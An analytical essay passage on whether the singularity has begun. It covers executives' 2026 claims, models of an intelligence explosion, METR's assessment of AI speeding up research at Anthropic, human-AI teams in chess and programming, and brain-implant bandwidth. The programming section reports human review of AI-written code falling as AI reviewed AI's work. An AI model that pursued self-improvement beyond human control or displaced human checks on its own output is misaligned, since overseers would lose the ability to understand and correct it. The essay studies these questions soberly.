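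In July 2026 he went further, saying on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported the remark and explained the singularity as AI becoming able to improve itself, but none of the remarks it quoted mentions self-improvement. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he added "this is the moment" but also said AI had advanced along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. These remarks are consistent if "the moment" means an important period he has long been waiting for, but not if it means a threshold, because he never named one.

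Riemer and Peter, replying to Altman, argue that a language model's internal settings are fixed after training, so it learns nothing from what it does, and that improving it takes another training run that humans start. They attribute to Vinge a definition of the singularity that requires machines to improve themselves, but his definition is broader. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require a model that rewrites itself, because a model with fixed settings could still design its successor. Their better point is that humans were still running the process of improving the models.

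Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In May 2026 he closed Google's annual developer conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Afterwards, in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, he said that he interprets the word to mean "the era that we're in". He seems to have meant that we are at the start of that era. At the same conference, according to *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis* in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta, he said he did not expect the world to wake up one day to a superintelligence. He expected fast, incremental improvement, after which nobody could say with certainty what the world would be like.

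The most precise date comes from Stripe, the payments company founded by the brothers Patrick and John Collison, which told investors that the singularity began on 1 January 2026. Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, broke the news of the letter in August. The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* reports that the letter's signers called the term vague and possibly overused, but pointed to a shift in long-term trends, including a sharp rise in the rate at which people were starting companies. Patrick Collison had already opened a conference on 29 April by calling it "day 119 of the singularity", as The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026) recounts. The Blaze takes him to mean an economic turning point, which seems right. A boom in new companies could happen without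 any superhuman mind, and 1 January looks like a date chosen for convenience. Stripe also profits from the boom. Its revenue rose 41% in the first half of the year, and most of the leading AI companies are its customers.

Elon Musk wrote in January that the world had entered the singularity. The Free Press Journal gives no definition or evidence from him, so his claim is hard to interpret.

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lectured to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Introducing the text in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) called it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", because AI was beginning to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. Of these claims, his comes closest to the idea that new minds are driving progress. But he cannot have meant that AI had started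 to reproduce itself without people. In May, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involvement. Anthropic wrote of that stage in June, in *When AI builds itself*, "We are not there yet".

None of these executives bases the claim on a merger. Altman came closest, but he was describing the future, when he expects some people will probably decide to "plug in".

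## How would AI set off an intelligence explosion, and has it begun?

The one serious piece of evidence offered by executives who say that the singularity has begun is that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. That resembles Good's feedback process, but many technologies help to improve themselves without exploding. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, and Xerox's own staff could then work slightly faster on the next photocopier, but the effect died out almost at once. Whether AI behaves differently depends on how much each improvement adds to the next one and how long the next one takes.

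### Three feedback loops

AI becomes more capable with better software or more computing power, which can come from better chips or more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three corresponding feedback loops. In the software loop, AI would do the work of researchers and engineers at AI companies, such as designing training algorithms and producing training data. In the chip technology loop, AI would do the research and design work of firms like Nvidia and TSMC, so that each new chip can do more. The chip production loop would also need robots to mine raw materials and to build and run the factories.

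All of these loops have delays. Companies take about three months to train a new leading model, though they can improve an existing one much faster. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but the first batch adds little to the world's stock. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months, so by one estimate, making as many chips as already existed might take about a year. A new chip factory takes years to build.

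| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Explosion it could produce | Chance that progress would accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and other software | About three months | Software explosion | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Quality of chips | Many months | AI-technology explosion, with the software loop | About 75% |
| Chip production | Number of chips | Years | Full-stack explosion, with both other loops | About 90% |

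The percentages are the authors' own judgments, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They expected AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies know their own work best. If the software loop proved too weak, an explosion could still come through chips but would probably be less sudden.

Each loop would eventually reach physical limits, which the authors thought were a long way off. They measured progress in effective computing power, so an algorithm that needs half the computing counts the same as doubling the hardware. Software alone might raise this by about 13 orders of magnitude, better chips by another 6, and making more chips on Earth by another 5. They equated three orders of magnitude with the step from OpenAI's GPT-3 to its GPT-4, so software alone might allow about four such steps. This estimate extrapolates a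 recent trend far beyond the data.

### When does a loop run away?

A simple model shows what separates a machine that only makes copies from one that sets off an intelligence explosion. Let S be the level of software and R the total research ever put into it, both set to 1 today. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles each time R doubles.

1. By this definition, S = Rʳ. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes software four times as good. If r is 1/2, software becomes only 1.41 times as good.
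2. While people do the research, better software doesn't make R grow any faster. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good gets through twice as much research a day. So dR/dt = kS, for some constant k.
3. Putting these together gives dR/dt = kRʳ. Dividing by R, the growth rate of research is kRʳ⁻¹.

If r is above 1, this growth rate rises without limit as research accumulates. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays at k and progress is exponential, as in Kurzweil's pair of equations. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

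Suppose that r is 2 and the first doubling of total research takes twelve months. Software is then four times as good, so research goes four times as fast. The total is now twice as large, so doubling it again needs twice as much new research. At four times the speed, that takes six months. The next doubling takes three months. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the curve reaches a mathematical singularity after twenty-four months.

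Now suppose that r is 1/2. After the first twelve months software is 1.41 times as good. The next doubling again needs twice as much research, but at 1.41 times the speed it takes seventeen months, and the one after that takes twenty-four. Solving the equation shows that software improves by the same fixed amount every year. Here is how good it becomes, as a multiple of its starting level, if total research first doubles after twelve months:

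| Time | r = 1/2 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 18 months | 1.6 | 2.8 | 16 |
| 21 months | 1.7 | 3.4 | 64 |
| 23 months | 1.8 | 3.8 | 576 |
| 10 years | 5.1 | 1,024 | no value |

The value is missing because the model breaks down at twenty-four months. Real software would approach its limits before then, so r would drop below 1 and progress would slow. Good's intelligence explosion therefore needs r to stay above 1 for quite some time.

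Naam is right that progress gets harder, but that does not rule out an intelligence explosion. When r is 2, each doubling of software takes 41% more research than the one before. Research still speeds up, because the AI systems doing it improve faster than the problems get harder.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out dramatic progress either. If a company replaced a thousand human researchers with AI equivalent to a million, progress would jump at first and then slow down. Davidson and colleagues would still call this an intelligence explosion if the jump were big enough.

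### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast AI software has become more efficient with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that range from 0.8 to 3.5 in different areas of AI. They also cite Davidson and Tom Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which adjusts for kinds of progress other than efficiency. At 1.2, an explosion would build gradually, with each doubling of total research taking about 87% as long as the last.

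*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the latest survey of this evidence. Its more than twenty authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic's Clark. It relies on a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes values below 1. Davidson is also an author, so the survey is not a wholly independent check on his own work.

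Chan and colleagues worked out what these numbers would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. They assumed that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability at first halves every 4.5 months, and that each later halving takes 76% as long as the one before. After about seventeen months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

Their estimate of how much extra researchers speed up progress looks generous. In their version of the model, doubling the number of researchers need not exactly double the pace of progress, and the estimates they averaged imply that it makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is odd, because extra researchers often duplicate each other's work, as the paper points out. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace, the same r would give a tenfold speed-up after about twenty-three months.

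The data also have problems. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the number of researchers, so some of the progress that these studies credit to research may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true r is lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and counting those would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by how many people had published papers, and nobody knows whether this makes their estimate of r too high or too low.

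### The shortage of computing power

The most important objection to the software loop is that AI researchers need to run experiments, and experiments use chips. Suppose a company wants to test new training methods, and each test is informative only if it uses a fiftieth of the company's chips for a month. The company can run fifty tests a month. A million AI researchers could choose better tests than a thousand humans, but they would still get only fifty results a month. Research would then not speed up in proportion to S, contrary to what the simple model assumes.

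More efficient algorithms may not help, because they reduce the compute needed for the company's biggest models as well as for its tests. If the company uses the freed compute to train a larger model, it needs larger tests too. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu in which a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

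It is unclear whether AI research needs large experiments. Researchers can already predict some of what a large model will do by training very small ones, and better researchers might predict more. But some ideas work only at large scale, and Chan and colleagues don't think the data can settle the question yet. Using AI to improve chips and make more of them would relieve the shortage of computing power, but with delays of months or years.

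Chan and colleagues discuss three other brakes:

- **Data.** The internet is not growing fast enough to supply even the present rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can replace some of this by generating their own attempts at a problem and learning from the successes. That works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but biology may still need slow laboratory work.
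- **Stubborn tasks.** If people keep a tenth of the work and do it no faster than before, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Davidson and others have shown that an explosion could in theory happen despite such tasks, provided that AI automates both software and hardware research quickly enough.
- **Training time.** A company that needs three months to train each generation can produce only four generations a year. It can improve one model repeatedly between training runs, but nobody knows how far that goes.

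### Why artificial minds suit a fast loop

An AI researcher has three advantages over a human one in such a loop. The most obvious is that a company can copy it. A human scientist takes decades to raise and educate, and the next one has to be taught all over again. Once a company has trained one good AI researcher, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day, so the chips could support the equivalent of about twenty million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading AI companies now employ. They say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and they assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

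Running more copies of an AI can't speed up work in which each step depends on the previous one, but a faster AI can. A company can run many AI researchers, or use the same computing power to run a few that think for longer or are more capable. Numbers alone are sometimes a poor substitute for ability. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people, who voted on their moves with advice from four strong players.

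The last advantage is that developers can change an AI directly. They can copy a model, train the copy differently, compare the two on the same problems and delete the worse one. When a change works, every new copy has it. Developers do not yet understand a network's internal settings well enough to rewrite them as a programmer rewrites code, so they mostly change the training. Changing the training is enough for Chalmers's extendible method.

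*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by less than 5% a year. On early 2025 trends, AI companies could run about ten times as many copies of a given model on the same chips each year, and their computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends mean AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. At that rate, if AI did 1% as much research as humans at the start of one year, it would do 25% as much a year later and more than six times as much the year after that.

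This comparison explains why AI could quickly go from a minor helper to the main researcher, but it counts copies, and doubling the copies does not necessarily double the useful research. The growth also depends on a rapid expansion of hardware. The paper projected that the largest training runs would grow by another factor of about 10,000 before hitting limits such as electricity supply within a decade. In its scenario without a software feedback loop, AI research effort grows at least twelvefold a year.

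### What AI already contributes

Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic's index of AI-led research measures the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. The index rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, though Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

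Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up the research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

OpenAI staff use AI in practically every part of the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. But according to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. They also acknowledge that models with good benchmark scores often don't make people more productive in practice.

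For software alone to set off an explosion, AI progress would have to keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding people, chips and other outside resources. Tom Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Drawing on this work, Chan and colleagues concluded that AI had not yet raised researchers' productivity enough to reach that point, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

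### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. One of their main pieces of evidence was an index that combines benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including three recent unreleased ones. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

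A faster pace alone does not show that AI is the cause. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply scaled up its training compute faster. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI develops its own successor. METR found that people were still in control at Anthropic and mostly used AI as an assistant.

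Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that he accepted this drawback because publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. In the same reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

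Staff who used the best internal model thought on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. If they were right, it is surprising that the company's progress only doubled. Perhaps they write code much faster but still have to wait for their experiments. They may also be bad at judging their own productivity. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey offered little evidence, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The same doubt applies to the new polls, which were informal.

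The blogger Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' benchmark scores alone could be read as showing a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models refute this reading. They raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from 1.7 in a recent system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a model. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's study, had put it at 1.5 or more. So the evidence for a doubling depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test.

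### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI is speeding up research dangerously. The company meets it if it observes or expects AI progress to be twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling and that continuing the trend seems likely to speed up progress even more. The company also meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost.

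In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that the speed-up was less than twofold. METR, which had access to the private version of Anthropic's report, calculated that the company's own figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. After METR's main study came out, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. She based this on the public version, as she had not seen the unredacted one.

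The company changed its own position within about two weeks, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of its prospectus:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- By 2 November it added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
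- On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It explained that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

A day before the last of these, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Zinner points out a good reason to act on expectations. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will be late. But the prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how large a speed-up it expects, or when.

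Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the original prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the company's business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Investors who accept that plan will welcome signs that it is working. But METR was not selling shares, and its estimate was close to Anthropic's, so commercial interest is a poor explanation for the company's change of position.

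### Has the explosion begun?

AI has very probably made AI research at Anthropic faster, perhaps about twice as fast. An intelligence explosion would require the speed-up to cause further speed-ups, and a single doubling doesn't show that this is happening. A company would see the same jump if it gave its staff a very good assistant and never improved it.

METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, and it found signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. If the pace at Anthropic is still about twice the old rate in late 2027, the 2026 speed-up will look like a one-off gain. If the pace has risen to four or five times the old rate, the case for an intelligence explosion will be much stronger.

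Even that would not prove that r is above 1. As long as people do some of the research, handing more of it to AI can speed up progress whatever the value of r, just as replacing a thousand researchers with a million would. The model's prediction applies once AI does all the research. If r is below 1, progress would start to slow after that point, unless more or better chips kept it going.

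## Can people joined to computers become superhuman?

One form of intelligence amplification joins people to computers, in the hope that people can keep doing the research themselves. A person can use a computer as an external device, as nearly everyone now does, or connect to it through a brain–computer interface. In the most extreme version, software takes over the work of the brain.

### Chess teams

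In 1993 Vinge suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but he wondered how much anyone had studied what a player could achieve with one. Allowing computers into tournaments had stimulated AI research, and he hoped that team events would do the same for intelligence amplification.

Garry Kasparov had the same idea after he lost to Deep Blue in 1997. Twelve years earlier he had played thirty-two chess computers at once and won every game. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled wanting "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". Some of the world's top players tried this in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002. Online "freestyle" tournaments followed, in which players could use any help they liked.

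Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the best-known of these in 2005. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they were rated 1685 and 1398, and that some of their opponents were grandmasters rated a thousand points higher. By the usual rating formula, a player that much weaker scores about one point in every 300 games. But the amateurs ran four chess programs on three ordinary computers, and in the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and his strong partner, who also had computers. Some spectators suspected that a famous player was secretly helping them. Kasparov denied that it was him and pointed out that the rules would have allowed it.

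Kasparov concluded from his experiments that "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone" (quoted in De Cremer and Kasparov, 2021), and also to a strong human who used a machine badly. One surprising tournament can't establish that, but there is some evidence from a larger sample. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by teams between 2005 and 2008 with about as many by programs playing alone. It evaluates their moves with Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched Stockfish's, but slightly under half of the top places on two measures of how serious their errors were. So the teams probably had an edge, though a smaller one than the story of the two amateurs suggests.

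In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen explains that the human in these teams usually decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed. This helps explain the amateurs' victory, because knowing the habits of four programs can matter more than knowing chess. Then the programs became so strong that it no longer made sense for a person to choose between them. Researchers at Google DeepMind later combined up to ten differently trained versions of a chess program, with software choosing between them, and the combination played better than the original program alone.

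The change has gone furthest in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and may use any program. Edwards (2023), who had just won the world championship, describes it in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In a 2017 game he beat the Russian champion with a bishop move he had prepared in advance. The move seemed to lose a piece, and programs of the time missed it unless they searched deeply. A year later, ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* still described opening research as a collaboration between human and program. Programs based on neural networks then took over. Edwards won his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error, whereas Hans Berliner had won the title in an earlier era with a margin of twelve.

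One of Edwards's games in the championship final shows how little was left for him to do. He spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance one pawn. The next stage of his plan would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules would then have let his opponent claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn anyway. Strong events now regularly end without a single win. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so these draws don't prove that the players contribute nothing. But if some players still added much to their programs, they ought to be beating the others.

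In the LessWrong post *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) passed on a prediction by the essayist Gwern Branwen that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years, because the human would soon be only a liability. That is roughly what happened in chess. A commenter objected that chess has a limited set of moves and hides nothing from either player, so it may be a poor guide to other things people do. The objection seems fair, and answering it requires evidence from other kinds of work.

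### When does a human partner help?

A simple calculation shows how a partner can go from useful to harmful without getting any worse. Suppose a program makes the right decision with probability p, and a woman checks every decision. She corrects a fraction c of its mistakes, but she also overrules a fraction s of its right decisions and spoils them. The share of right decisions is then p + (1 − p)c − ps, so she helps only if (1 − p)c is larger than ps. If she corrects half of the mistakes and spoils one right decision in twenty, the results are:

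| Program alone | Program with her |
|---|---|
| 70% right | 81.5% right |
| 90% right | 90.5% right |
| 95% right | 92.8% right |
| 99% right | 94.6% right |

She stops being useful once the program is right about 91% of the time. To improve a program that is right 99% of the time, she would have to spoil fewer than about one in 200 of its right decisions. Her real position is probably worse, because the mistakes a very good program still makes tend to be hard to spot.

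Experiments show the same pattern. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) separates augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which the pair does better than either alone. Only synergy shows that the person still adds something. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but the pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone.

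In experiments where the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The AI in these experiments was much weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, there will now be many tasks where the pair used to do better than the person alone but does worse than today's AI alone.

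*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes several ways people make a better AI's results worse. They accept a wrong answer because the system seems authoritative, or reject a right one because they don't understand it. They also become less watchful after seeing many correct answers. Training might help with some of this, but not much if the person knows nothing that the AI doesn't. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that a gain from teamwork needs a definite source, such as different information, objectives or abilities. For example, a nurse who has just seen the patient may improve a computer's diagnosis even if the computer knows far more medicine.

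Synergy does sometimes occur. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested it on deciding how much stock to order. A standard planning algorithm always made the first recommendation. Then either a person made the final decision, a language model did, or the language model revised the recommendation before a person decided. The full team scored 0.534 on average over three sets of demand figures, about 10% higher than the better of the other two arrangements, which scored 0.484. The researchers calculated that this difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. However, this is one task, and a better language model might leave the person with less to add, as better programs did in chess.

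### AI writes code faster than people can check it

Programming is closer than chess to the work an intelligence explosion would require, and the evidence about it has changed quickly. In a trial of early-2025 tools, sixteen experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks on projects they knew well when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. Earlier trials on isolated tasks had found speed-ups of 21% to 56%. All of these trials were short.

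*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before they go in) each engineer completed. The company put no limit on how much AI its staff could use, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

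The developers reached the target in the tenth month. Starting to use AI immediately raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the gain grew with further use. The researchers' main estimate is that by April 2026 AI use had made a typical developer about 1.5 times as productive on this measure. The rest of the doubling reflected changes across the whole company. The size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start, and two stricter comparisons put the average gain at only 14% to 18%. The extra pull requests did not come only from splitting work into smaller pieces, since the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61.

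By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were just clicks on "approve". The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

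The share of pull requests that got written reviews fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the company got about 1.7 times as many written reviews as before. If it had insisted on keeping the old rate, the same amount of careful human reviewing would have allowed only about 1.7 times the old output. It reached 3.1 times by letting AI check much of the work that AI had written.

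This does not seem to have done much visible harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes, and AI-written changes didn't lead to an unusual number of bug fixes. But He and colleagues warn that such measures miss some defects and reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain. They also can't show whether anybody still understands the code.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among the heaviest automators,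 whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. But it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can't be the whole explanation. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that project members closed most AI-assisted change requests without any explicit review. Newer contributors got such changes through faster than core members did.

### Less and less to amplify

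Working with AI can make a person's results much better while the person's share of the work shrinks. An (2025), in *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?*, points out that if amplification is measured by dividing the machine's share of the thinking by the human's, it is greatest just before the person becomes unnecessary. The ratio is 9 when the machine does 90% of the work, 99 when it does 99%, and undefined when it does everything, because the human's share is then zero.

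An expects people to remain necessary because, as AI takes over routine tasks, the most valuable work moves to harder problems, where an expert's judgement still decides the outcome. An experienced lawyer, for instance, notices an exemption that the software missed, while a junior colleague copies the software's draft word for word. This is plausible as long as experts are better than AI at some problems, but in chess there were eventually no such problems left. An's evidence is also limited, since it comes mainly from other people's studies and informal observation of ten to twenty colleagues. His claim that optimization still requires values is stronger, and Brin's picture also left values to the human brain.

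Vinge hoped to avoid this problem by making decision-support systems more symmetrical, so that the user guided the program as much as the program informed the user. The chess teams of 2005 worked somewhat like that. They were probably better than any human or program of their time, which made them a small but real case of superhuman ability through amplification. Their advantage lasted only until programs became so strong that human help no longer improved their play. People may keep such an advantage longer in research than they did in chess, because research involves open-ended questions and slow experiments, but nobody knows how long.

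### How fast can a brain exchange information?

A brain–computer interface might let people keep up with machines by connecting the two more closely. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, complains of a "bandwidth problem". According to MindBlog's *The unbearable slowness of being* (2025), one of his long-term goals is a direct link that bypasses slow speech and writing.

Bandwidth is the amount of information a connection carries each second. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024. A fast typist working at 120 words a minute types about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each new letter carries only about one bit, so she produces about 10 bits a second.

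Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that this is roughly the limit for human behaviour in general, while the senses take in about a billion bits a second. A good-quality online video needs about 8 million, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, gives a higher limit in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, where he puts perception and behaviour consistently below 50 bits a second across a wide range of tasks.

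Vinge had suggested two possible speeds for brain interfaces in 1993. He thought that even 100 bits a second would be of great use to stroke patients, and that plugging into the optic nerve might provide about a million. Here is how these figures compare with some speeds that researchers have measured in paralysed patients:

| Connection | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|
| Information reaching the senses | 1,000,000,000 |
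| Optic nerve link, as Vinge imagined it | 1,000,000 |
| Vinge's modest link for patients | 100 |
| Upper limit on perception and behaviour, according to Angle | 50 |
| Human behaviour, according to Zheng and Meister | 10 |
| Neuralink's first patient, moving a cursor | 8 |
| Stanford patient, speaking through an implant (2023) | 5 |
| Stanford patient, imagining handwriting (2021) | 1.5 |

The last two figures are based on one bit per letter and don't account for mistakes. The cursor score measures choices among squares on a screen, so it isn't strictly comparable.

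Vinge's modest link is ten times as fast as Zheng and Meister think anybody can act. According to Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, they suggest that a brain would send information through an implant at the same 10 bits a second as through a mouth or a hand. If so, an implant could restore a paralysed person's abilities but would not let a healthy person send her thoughts to a computer much faster than she can by speaking or typing.

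The estimate may not settle the matter, though, because Zheng and Meister calculated it from people using their ordinary senses and muscles, and a device might tap signals that never reach the muscles. In 2025 Paradromics reported decoding more than 200 bits a second from the hearing areas of a sheep's brain, which shows that electrodes can carry far more than 10 bits a second. But those signals represented sounds that the researchers were playing to the sheep, and taking in a sound is much easier than deciding what to say.

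Sending information to a computer faster would also do little for reasoning. A mathematician who writes 2,000 words in a day at 120 words a minute spends about 17 minutes typing. An infinitely fast connection would save her those 17 minutes, but working out the proof would take just as long. Faster input has a similar problem, because the eyes already supply far more information than the brain can consciously use.

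To make someone cleverer, an implant would probably have to take part in the thinking, for example by holding ideas in memory that the brain would otherwise lose. Vinge wrote that even a link through the optic nerve would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and a huge web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast connection on top of the brain's existing pathways would be "vastly more intractable". He suggested starting with animal embryos, so that the brain could grow around the device. He did not expect any gain in intelligence from the first years of such experiments, and they would be of no use to adults.

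### What implants have shown

Brain implants have become impressive medical devices. In 2021 a team led from Stanford University enabled a paralysed man to write 90 characters a minute by imagining hand movements. In 2023 the Stanford researchers decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease, who could no longer speak clearly, at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. With a large vocabulary, the system got about one word in four wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reached about 97% accuracy for another patient with the disease, at around 32 words a minute.

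In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed below the shoulders in a diving accident, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Neuralink reported that he controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second, while its engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The implant greatly improved his life, and it brought him close to the speed of a healthy person using a mouse.

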